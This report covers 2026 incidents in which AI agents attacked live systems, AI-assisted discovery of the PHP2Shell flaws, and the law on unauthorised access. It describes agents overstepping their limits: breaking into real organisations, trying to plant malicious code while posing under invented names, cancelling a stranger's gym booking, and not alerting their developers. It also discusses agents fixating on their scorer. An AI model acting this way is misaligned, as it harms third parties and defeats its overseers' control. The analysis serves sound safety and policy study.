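Hugging Face discovered the attack on its systems and made it public in mid-July. Nolan reports that OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible and announced it the next day. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports a one-week gap between the two companies' announcements, while Smalley reports five days. None of the roughly 1,200 agents involved had alerted OpenAI, although a handful had considered it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

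The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the live systems of a real organisation. All three happened in tests run with Irregular, an AI security lab. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

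Claude was given a hacking puzzle with a prompt that described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic explains, in a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), that Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. One company became a target because it shared a name with the fictional company in the puzzle.

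Claude got in through basic security mistakes, such as weak passwords and addresses that required no login, much like those ARTEMIS found on Stanford's network.

Meta reported a similar incident in August, also during security testing.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, some of them aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

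In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a program whose code is public on GitHub, mistakenly believing the program was connected with the puzzle. The agent invented people to vouch for the change and wrote to the program's maintainers under false names. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the malware. The maintainer refused the change.

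AISI says the most serious attempts failed and it found no resulting harm, but some actions had a limited effect. A suspicious outsider ran the malicious code in a sandbox to see what it did, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox. AISI concedes that the agent came close to succeeding in several cases, and that vigilant people stopped it when no technical barrier reliably would have.

AISI published the number of runs, so readers can calculate how often such actions occurred, which they can't do for the probed websites. Nine of the ten runs that included such an action used Mythos 5, about 21% of that model's 43 runs. The tenth was one of 35 runs (3%) with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. These rates are rough because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and because the runs were not independent, since later agents found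 and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are a far smaller proportion than AISI reported, but the two counts measure different things. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted any unsanctioned action. Anthropic included every run in which Claude might have got online, and counted only successful break-ins.

AISI's security staff noticed the problem after three days, when they spotted unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI then told GitHub and contacted the others affected before publishing its report in early August. It handled the incident far better than OpenAI handled the one involving Medicare, though AISI admits that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

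### A place in a gym class

In August an Australian named Andrew described how his AI agent had cheated a stranger out of a place in a gym queue. He worked for a company that sells AI products and was testing OpenClaw, an agent platform, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. TechSpot's *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) reports on his interview with the broadcaster ABC and the agent's messages to him.

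Andrew asked the agent to book a popular class. It soon reported a way to reserve places weeks before the gym meant to offer them. He was fourth on the waiting list for another class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by cancelling the first person's place on the list. "You've moved from #4 to #3 already," it told him. Andrew asked it to put the other person back, but it could not.

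This is broken access control, the flaw in the invoice example. A careful tester would have used two accounts of their own, but the agent proved the flaw in a way that harmed a stranger and that it could not undo.

TechSpot describes the case as Australia's first reported example of an agent exploiting a live system during a routine task. OpenAI's agent had broken into the Medicare portal seven weeks earlier, but the public did not know that yet.

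The evidence is weaker than for Medicare because it comes from the user and his agent, not the owner of the booking system. Andrew's question also invited the agent to look for a way round the queue, though he never asked it to remove anybody. Still, he was an ordinary user with an errand, not a laboratory that had removed a model's safeguards. The agent also immediately told him what it had done, which none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did for OpenAI.

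### Why the agents did it

In most of these cases the agent had got stuck. The figures on the data sites were hard to get, and the gym class was full. The clearest numbers come from the Hugging Face case, where the agents were working on 898 hacking tasks. No earlier OpenAI model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on a shared message board, according to *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026). OpenAI blamed the incident partly on its agents' persistence with tasks that looked impossible.

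Similarly, in a number of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the puzzle only by going beyond the intended task. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks do not fully explain it.

The agents' training is a likely reason they attacked a site when they could have reported that the data was unavailable. A model that is rewarded for a correct answer but not for admitting failure will learn to keep trying other methods, including attacks. Cotra, a researcher who investigated the Hugging Face incident, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer, the program that would grade them. The requests to the Department of Education also seem to have come from agents whose answers would be graded.

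Transluce suggests the agents may have learned to probe over one or more training runs. Its records show simple look-ups in November 2025, cleverer methods in March and attempted attacks by May. Cable's team says this pattern is consistent with learning but does not prove it, and the November evidence is weak. Newer and more capable models, or harder questions, could have produced the same sequence. OpenAI could check, since it knows which model sent each request and how it trained that model.

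If training causes this probing, developers could penalise it during training, but *Fixed or just hidden?* warns that such penalties can select for misbehaviour that the model conceals. An agent that attacks a site and says so, as the gym agent did, is easier to correct than one that hides the attack.

Willison (2026) puts more weight on missing safeguards, arguing that once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled filters, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". He is right that restricting access or keeping the filters on might have prevented the incident. But 112 of the 122 runs took place under the same conditions without any such attack, so something else has to explain why the agent chose to attack in the other ten. Missing filters are an even weaker explanation of the gym case, in which a customer was using a commercial model.

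Unclear or false instructions matter most in the Irregular tests, where Claude had been told that nothing it could reach was real. According to Defense One (2026), Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had mentioned the internet access. This is plausible, but the security company Sophos points out that one of the models, Opus 4.7, kept attacking after realising it was inside a live system. Happe and Cito's laboratory example also shows that some models will attack systems they have been explicitly told not to attack.

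AISI had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. Future testers can easily add it to a prompt. But few people who want a school statistic or a place in a gym class would think to add such instructions. Andrew, for example, never told his agent not to cancel other people's bookings.

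## Flaws in software that many websites share: PHP and a WordPress plugin

The agents described so far found flaws in live websites by sending requests to other people's servers. A tester can also find such flaws without contacting the site, by studying a copy of the freely available software it runs on.

Testers can look for flaws in PHP or a WordPress plugin on their own machines without a site owner's permission, because no one else's site is involved. A careless test can crash only the tester's machine, and the tester can repeat an attack as often as needed while reading the full source code.

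A flaw in shared software is harder to fix than a flaw in a single website. An insurer can fix a flaw in its own login page by correcting that page once. When the flaw is in shared software, its developers can publish a fix, but thousands or millions of website owners have to install it. Until they do, anyone who knows about the flaw can use it against their sites.

### Two flaws in PHP

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language for server code (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). On 21 October 2026 the PHP project fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a server without logging in. The Hacker News pointed out that the flaws were in PHP itself, so a site was at risk even if its own code was secure.

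Both flaws involve requests that PHP abandons halfway. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) outlines them. PHP limits the memory each request may use. In the first flaw, if a request reached that limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half-written and later treat it as complete, which corrupted its memory. In the second, an error at the wrong point left PHP with a reference to memory from an earlier request, and a later request could then use that memory.

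The danger depended on how a server ran PHP. When PHP ran inside the Apache web server, a common arrangement, researchers took control under default settings before any of the site's own code had run. With PHP-FPM, another arrangement, they had to go through the site's application.

### A model with a hint from 2004

The security firm Calif began studying PHP on 30 July as part of an OpenAI programme that connects security researchers with the maintainers of widely used software. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first flaw, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Calif and OpenAI each reported the underlying error on 11 August, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

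Calif had not expected to find anything critical. The firm writes in *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* that every laboratory had already examined PHP extensively with AI. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the work on the language, had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Those efforts had not revealed how serious the problem was.

Calif credits its success to asking the right questions, which it took from the work of Stefan Esser, who now works with the firm. In 2004 Esser found a way to attack PHP remotely through its memory limit. A few days into the audit, the questions led to the first part of an attack on WordPress, the popular software for building websites. The researchers then looked for better versions and found two. Because people chose the target and supplied the initial idea, the work rates no higher than A3 on the scale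 that Lbath and colleagues use.

The first flaw was also only partly unknown. A PHP developer had seen signs of it in 2024 while fixing a different problem that outside auditors had reported. The team thought an attack might be possible but could not find one. Calif and its model proved that it was possible, and from 11 August, fixing the flaw was the Foundation's top security priority.

Three reports of one error in 13 days are hard to reconcile with the low yearly rediscovery rate, about 5.7%, that Lbath and colleagues cite. Calif was working in OpenAI's own programme and everyone was examining the same famous target, so the reports were not a random sample, but attackers can also choose famous targets.

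### From private report to public leak

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI report the first flaw | 0 |
| 24 August | Wiz sends its report | 13 |
| 25 September | Developers submit a draft fix | 45 |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack | 67 |
| 18 October | Developers finish the fix | 68 |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | Word leaks | 70 |
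| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases the fix | 71 |
| 22 October | Original release date | 72 |

The fix was slow because so much of PHP relied on the old behaviour. It changed 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026). PHP's developers still finished it within the 90 days that finders commonly allow.

Within a day, several people then made information about the flaws public. An anonymous post on the forum Hacker News soon came down, but screenshots had already spread. Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after the firm deleted it. The security company watchTowr confirmed the flaws were real and gave their official identifiers, while acknowledging that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday".

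Early on the 21st, according to the Foundation, the software distributor Chainguard published packages that contained the fix, which it had received in advance on condition that it wait. Attackers could study the fix while most PHP users had no access to it. PHP brought its release forward by a day but could not release the fix at once because people were still packaging it. Chainguard did not respond when Greig asked about this.

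The leak spread far more alarm than useful advice. Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, found that the rumours were right about the danger but got most of the details wrong. Some posts listed PHP 6, which was never released, among the versions at risk. The most popular emergency setting protected against only one route to the second flaw, and none of the write-ups he read mentioned the temporary measure that PHP's advisory listed first for the more serious flaw.

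### Why sites closed, and what attackers managed

For about 23 hours after the leak, website owners knew that a dangerous flaw existed but had no official fix to install. In *PHP2Shell*, Tsai (2026) quotes a PHP developer who insisted that updating PHP was the only protection. An owner who believed this could either keep the site online at risk of attack or restrict access until a fix was released.

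The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on the 21st, and some Japanese banks closed theirs. Taking sites offline was a precaution and does not show that anyone had broken into them (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

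InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who were still confused after the release and spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed.

By 22 October, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

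By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of a mass attack. Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws, compromised 24 firewalls (the devices that guard a network's edge) and entered a network with ties to the US government.

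Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of a mass attack doesn't settle the question, because owners had taken many of the likely targets offline or updated them. The BSI's assessment is better evidence that the danger was less immediate than people feared. But an owner deciding on 20 October had only the leak as evidence, and a few hours offline would do little harm compared with losing control of a server.

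### Millions of servers to update

The fix covers PHP 8.2 and later, because the project no longer maintains older versions. Greig reports that VirusTotal, a security service, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) used versions that no longer receive fixes. Only 85,000 (1.7%) had been running the latest releases available before the emergency, which means few owners were updating promptly.

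Cisco's security researchers were more pessimistic, estimating that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive the fix. Neither figure is a count of servers that an attacker could definitely break into. Daubois traced the underlying error to PHP 5.3 but had seen no working attack on the oldest versions.

Website owners also had to update PHP more than once. By 26 October, researchers had revealed another flaw that could let an attacker run programs, and PHP planned no emergency fix (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). Sebastian Bergmann, a PHP developer, then found a flaw with the same severity rating as the original two, 9.2 out of 10. In *The wrong crash* (Bergmann, 2026), he explains that he had turned what the original two had in common into a rule: once a request is over, nothing that outlives it may still refer to its memory. A program could check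 this rule automatically, and about two weeks after the October release it identified the faulty part while he was trying to confirm a different error. PHP fixed this flaw on 19 November.

Someone with the source code can search all of it this way for flaws similar to a known one, while a tester on a live site would have to come across each one separately.

### Where a different choice would have helped

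In 2024, PHP's developers had their best chance to fix the flaw. They drafted several fixes, but each would have broken existing software, made it easier to overload servers or required changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus and kept restarting the discussion. The PHP Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure".

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, attributes the inaction to the belief that nobody could exploit the errors. That was part of the reason, and the belief was reasonable given the code the team was looking at. But Esser had shown twenty years earlier that attackers could exploit PHP's memory limit, so the team had reason to assume that somebody would eventually do so again. A fix in 2024 would have been just as awkward to write, but the team would have had no known attack to keep secret.

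The team was also short of people and money. The outside audit in 2024 lasted two months and covered only the most critical parts of the code because of its limited budget, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). The Foundation has since asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for more security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*). The request is self-interested but fair, given how many businesses the October emergency disrupted.

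It is less clear that PHP should have told fewer people in advance. Cloudflare and others used the warning to prepare protections, and distributors needed the fix early so that their users could update immediately. But each extra recipient made a leak more likely. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI's plan for later cases lets maintainers decide who is told about a flaw first.

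Calif could have avoided its mistake with the video without disadvantaging anyone. Chainguard's decision is easier to defend to its own customers than to everyone else, but it added risk for only a few hours, because attackers could see the fix anyway once PHP released it the same day. After the leak, PHP could have publicised its own temporary measure immediately. This would have given attackers a hint about the cause, but they already had screenshots and a video, and site owners were changing the wrong setting.

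Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws three days before the leak, so the leak may not fully explain the attacks. The person responsible may have found the flaws independently, heard about them in confidence or been a researcher running a test. If it was an attacker, secrecy had already failed and releasing the fix earlier would have helped a good deal, but the developers did not finish it until the day after the attempt.

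### A reporter and two free models

PHP2Shell was the work of a specialist firm on an exceptionally valuable target. Greg Otto, a CyberScoop journalist with no coding experience, used a MacBook and two free AI models to find a smaller flaw. He found, tested and reported it in six hours, according to *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026).

His flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin that lets site administrators edit files and run code on the server. More than 40,000 sites use it. The flaw allows cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in administrator's browser into sending a request that the site accepts as the administrator's own. WordPress supplies a token that helps developers check that a request came from the intended page.

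Before Otto had looked at any code, he used one of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, to narrow his search. Its answers led him to popular software that thousands of experts were not already examining, then to WordPress add-ons, and then to add-ons that handle files. He chose WPIDE himself. A model then gave him instructions to install it and search its code for a particular piece of text. Otto admits that he did not know what the text meant and simply followed the instructions.

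Otto carried out the steps himself, so this was not the work of an AI agent. The case is close to A1 on the scale Lbath and colleagues use, where a system only advises a person. It shows how much skill the advice could replace, though Otto had some advantages over a complete beginner. He covers cybersecurity for a living and knew roughly how the industry works and where to send a report.

Patchstack, a company that keeps a database of flaws in WordPress software, confirmed his finding within 24 hours, and the flaw received an official identifier. But this is one person's success, and we don't know how many other beginners spent six hours on an add-on and found nothing. The flaw is also much harder to use on a large scale than PHP2Shell, because an attacker must trick an administrator at each site.

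Otto got the idea from a talk by OpenAI's Michael Aiello about the poor AI-written reports that overwhelm the maintainers of free software. Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A beginner who can't judge a model's output adds to this work unless somebody like Patchstack checks the report first.

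### What shared code does not contain

Studying source code can uncover errors that a tester on a live site would probably never recognise. The PHP flaws remained for more than a decade, even though strangers probed servers running PHP every day. To someone testing from outside, a request that ran out of memory would have looked like an ordinary failure. Only someone who could see PHP's internal data would have known that anything worse had happened.

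But examining shared software doesn't reveal flaws in the code a company wrote for itself. Examining PHP, however thoroughly, would not have uncovered the insurer's login error, because PHP contains no information about which inbox belongs to which customer. The missing ownership check on an invoice is the same kind of error.

Testing a copy of a program on a laptop also can't show how a site has set the program up. Many of the programs in which ARTEMIS found weaknesses at Stanford may have had no errors in their code, but their owners had set them up carelessly.

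Confirming a flaw in shared software doesn't show which sites an attacker can break into. With PHP2Shell, that depended on the version, how the server ran PHP, and sometimes the site's own application. A site's owner can check these with internal access, and can also give an agent the site's private code and an isolated copy to attack. An outsider has to send requests to the live site to find out.

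## Whether testing a live website is lawful

In most countries it is an offence to enter a computer system without authorisation, and a good motive is no defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a British security consultant, and fined him £400, though the judge expressed regret. Cuthbert had given money to an online appeal for victims of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. The site behaved oddly and he feared it was a fake, so he sent it a path traversal request to check, but the site was genuine.

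Cuthbert's request was a crime because nobody with the authority to permit it had done so. Whether testing a live website is lawful therefore depends mostly on who can give permission, and on whether publishing a page on the open web already gives some. AI agents add another difficulty, because these offences usually require a person who intended to gain access.

### Britain's missing defence

The court convicted Cuthbert under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A person commits the Act's basic offence if they make a computer do anything, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, so a single request to a server can be enough.

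Security companies have campaigned for years for a legal defence for people who look for flaws in order to report them. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on one for researchers who meet certain safeguards. It was not yet law at that point, so a tester in Cuthbert's position could still have faced the same charge.

### Open pages and closed databases in the United States

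The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by going beyond the access they have. It now covers practically every computer connected to the internet, but it doesn't define "without authorization", so the courts have had to decide what the phrase means.

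In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Supreme Court decided that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was allowed into that part of the database and had only misused what he found. Three justices disagreed and, according to Reason's *Supreme Court Places Limits on What Actions Violate Federal Hacking Law*, accepted the government's view that using valid access in unapproved ways is a crime. Courts must now ask whether that part of the system was open to the person at all, and their purpose matters much less.

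Whether accessing a website breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) can depend on whether the site is open to the public. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ was copying public profiles from LinkedIn, which had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, thought this probably did not break the CFAA, since anyone could see the profiles without logging in. LinkedIn later won on the separate ground that hiQ had breached its terms of use. *AI Agents and the CFAA*, a post by the law professor Orin Kerr, combines this ruling with an earlier one against a company called Power Ventures. On his reading, an owner's limits on access matter under the CFAA only if visitors have to log in.

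The absence of a login does not make every test of a page lawful. A library that opens its catalogue to everyone has not opened the database behind it, and an SQL injection enters that closed part of the system. The Supreme Court's definition of access in *Van Buren* includes entering "a particular part of a computer system, such as files, folders, or databases". The Medicare portal had no login either, but nobody had invited visitors to read its program files.

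Changing a number in a web address is a harder case, because the request looks like any other. In 2010 two men found that AT&T's website would reveal an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the device's identification number. They guessed numbers and collected more than 100,000 addresses. A jury convicted one of them, Andrew Auernheimer, under the CFAA, but in 2014 an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, without deciding whether guessing the numbers was a crime. A tester who opens a stranger's invoice this way still can't be sure whether it is a crime, although most shops' sites, unlike AT&T's, would require a login to see the invoice.

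Since May 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. Someone who demands money from the owner to keep quiet about a flaw is not acting in good faith. A tester who runs an agent on a hospital's site with no limit on what it might send could not easily claim that the test was designed to avoid harm.

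The policy binds only federal prosecutors, and most states have their own computer crime laws. The department can withdraw the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't stop the site's owner from suing. Under the CFAA, anyone who has lost at least $5,000 within a year because of a violation can sue, and time spent responding can count towards that amount. When Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, it relied on the hours its employees had spent detecting and blocking Perplexity's software. A website owner who hires a consultant for a few days to find out what a stranger's test did could quickly reach $5,000.

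However, a newer instruction to prosecutors, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, conclude that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order can change how often prosecutors bring charges, but it can't change what the CFAA forbids or what a private company can sue for, so most of that exposure must have existed already.

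### Belgium, Portugal and Germany

The European Union requires its members to make intentional, unauthorised access a crime but leaves them to decide whether to protect researchers. Belgium has had a safe harbour since 2023. A person may look for flaws in a system in Belgium without the owner's permission, provided that they:

- have no intent to defraud or harm anyone;
- do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that the flaw exists;
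- notify the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it, and send a full report within 72 hours;
- publish nothing without the centre's agreement.

Portugal added a similar rule to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It covers only researchers whose sole aim is to improve security and who seek no financial gain beyond ordinary professional pay, so it does not cover a person who tests a site uninvited in the hope of a reward. The rule excludes methods such as flooding a server with traffic, tricking staff, stealing passwords and installing malicious software. The researcher must report the flaw at once and, within ten days of the fix, delete any data obtained.

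Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 that would have exempted people who access a system to find and report a flaw, if the access was necessary for that purpose. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the next one promised in 2025 to give security researchers legal certainty.

Legislators wrote these conditions with human testers in mind, and an AI agent makes some of them harder to meet. The person responsible for the agent must limit it to what is necessary, even though they can't predict its next request. A tester in Portugal would also have to make sure that any copies held by the company that runs the model were deleted in time.

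Neither safe harbour would have helped OpenAI much in the Medicare case, because its agent was looking for spending data, not trying to improve anyone's security. OpenAI would also have missed Belgium's one-day reporting deadline, since it took at least 29 days to report the flaw after discovering the breach.

### How an owner gives permission

A tester with the owner's permission rarely needs a safe harbour. A company that hires a penetration tester signs a contract that names the systems, dates and methods. A bug bounty programme gives the public similar permission through its scope.

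A website's owner can only give permission to test what it controls. A shop's website may run on one company's servers, take payments through a second and handle customer messages through a third, and the shop's consent doesn't necessarily cover any of them. In 2019 police in Iowa arrested two penetration testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired them to break in, but the county disputed the state's right to allow it. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. An agent that follows links from one site to the next can end up testing systems the owner doesn't control without anyone noticing.

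Many programmes also state that testing within their rules counts as authorised and that the owner will not sue. The authorisation protects the tester more than the promise does, because authorised access is not an offence, while the promise binds only the owner and not prosecutors.

The law is less clear when a tester attacks a permitted system in a forbidden way, as XBOW's agent did when it tested sites for a programme that banned automatic scanners. Because the owner had opened those systems to testers, a court that followed *Van Buren* might treat the ban as a term of the agreement. Breaking it could then get a tester expelled but wouldn't make the test a crime. But *Van Buren* left open whether a written rule alone can close off part of a system, and many policies say that permission lapses when a tester breaks the rules. The law is clearer after an expulsion. In the Power Ventures case,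 the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable because it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a letter from Facebook telling it to stop.

A vulnerability disclosure policy may give no permission to test. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites reports of flaws in Medicare and the agency's other online services, but it tells people not to "test or try to access our systems" to look for them. The page was last updated on 5 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, so the agency's rules would have prohibited the break-in even if a well-meaning volunteer had done it by hand.

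Services Australia's policy is somewhat inconsistent about testing. The agency lists SQL injection and zero-days among the flaws it wants reported, and asks for the steps to reproduce a flaw and any code or test accounts the reporter created. Few people could supply all that without testing the site. The agency also publicly thanks five people for their reports, so it evidently welcomes what some testers find. But anyone who reads the policy strictly will not test the site, so the agency will hear mainly from people who are less careful about the law.

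By contrast, the United States has since 2020 required its civilian federal agencies to publish policies listing the systems the public may test, and to promise not to take legal action against people who test them in good faith.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute about shopping is the closest a US appeals court has come to the question of agents. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional AI agent that can search for goods on Amazon and buy them for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site. Perplexity kept going and did not label the agent's requests in a way that would have let Amazon block them. In March 2026 a district court ordered it to stop. In August the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Smith. In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's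 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling depends on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer, which is the only one that exchanges messages with Amazon. The agent sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions about what to do next. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, with the agent's help. The agent is a tool and could not itself be the one accessing them, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word means a person or an organisation.

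The court also worried that if Perplexity's access were a crime, shoppers who asked the agent to buy something might be guilty of aiding that crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant that. US courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused.

The ruling concerned a preliminary order, so the case continues. Smith stressed that the court had not created a new legal regime for agents, had not considered other kinds of claim, and might decide differently if a company controlled its agent more closely. Nobody had accused the agent of exploiting a flaw.

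The ruling's reasoning still matters when an agent does exploit a flaw, because it places responsibility first on the user. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), your agent can't violate hacking law, but you might. This reasoning would not have helped OpenAI pass on responsibility in the Medicare case, because the agent was internal. OpenAI was both its developer and its user, and the agent did not reach the government's server through a customer's computer.

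### Who meant to break in

Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, says that a person who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would certainly be committing a crime. The same is true of a person who tells an agent to do it, because the law has long treated someone who acts through an unwitting helper, such as a child or a courier, as having committed the act themselves. The legal question is harder when nobody told the agent to break in.

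**The user** chose the task, started the agent and stood to benefit. But someone who asks for figures on medical spending doesn't intend a break-in, and usually doesn't know that one is happening. A user's knowledge and intent can change during a task. Andrew, the man with the gym booking, was told by his agent that it could get round the booking rules, and then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list. A prosecutor could argue that by then he knew roughly what he was asking for. He could answer that he had only asked a question, and that the agent cancelled a stranger's place before telling him how it would move him up.

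**The developer** trained the model and, in the security tests, also switched off safeguards. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* argues that OpenAI's own announcement of the attack on Hugging Face describes every element of a CFAA violation. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* replies that this argument works only if the model's purpose counts as the intent the law requires, which would mean treating the model as a person. The Ninth Circuit views the agent as a tool, which supports the objection.

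Cohen and colleagues also point to the part of the CFAA that covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off, and with some connection to the internet, could be reckless. It could well be, but recklessness in that offence concerns only the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access.

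Their two precedents both involve deliberate acts with unintended effects. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program he had written to get into other people's computers. It copied itself across the early internet and disabled many computers, and the courts upheld his conviction although the damage went far beyond his plans. In the other case, owners sued Porsche over a software update that it had sent deliberately but that had unintended effects on their cars. Both cases would help against a developer that sent an agent to break into a system and misjudged the consequences. They are less help with the Medicare agent, because OpenAI had asked it to do research.

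It is therefore possible that nobody is guilty. Techdirt describes this as the general view of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, since no human decided to break in, and adds that the incidents did little real damage. Charging someone with helping the agent runs into the same problem, because courts require deliberate participation for that too, according to Just Security. Techdirt also cites TechCrunch's more cynical suggestion that US prosecutors might be more willing to bring charges if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company.

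On the facts known so far, "nobody" is probably the right answer for the Medicare breach under US law. It is a weaker answer for the next breach, because a company that has already found its agents breaking into websites can't be as surprised when it happens again. US courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge when someone believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it. It is less certain that deliberate ignorance can substitute for intent, and suspecting that some agent will attack some site is very different from intending to access a particular server. An unfortunate side effect of the present law is that a company can more honestly say it didn't know if it monitors its agents less.

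### Whether OpenAI broke Australian law

The same problem arises under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code. A person commits an offence if they intentionally cause unauthorised access to restricted data, or change it, knowing they have no right to. A person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. OpenAI built the agent, gave it the task and connected it to the internet, so causation should be easy to prove.

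The "restricted data" requirement is harder to meet. The term covers data that an access control system protects, and the Medicare portal did not require a password. A prosecutor would argue that the server normally kept visitors out of its program files and that the agent got past this control. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the server supplied the files on request. The more serious offence in section 477.2 fits poorly because, according to AustLII's legal guide *Computer-Based Crime*, it concerns changes to data that cause impairment, and the agent's small test file seems to have impaired nothing.

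Intent is the hardest part to prove. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, its article on the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, expects this to be difficult when a model acts on its own or outside its parameters. Evidence held abroad would make a case harder still. If the defendant is a company, the code also lets a court find the necessary intention in a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. Prosecutors would still need to show that OpenAI tolerated break-ins, which is different from being slow to notice one.

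Several Australian AI experts have called for OpenAI to be prosecuted. On 10 November 2026 a journalist asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

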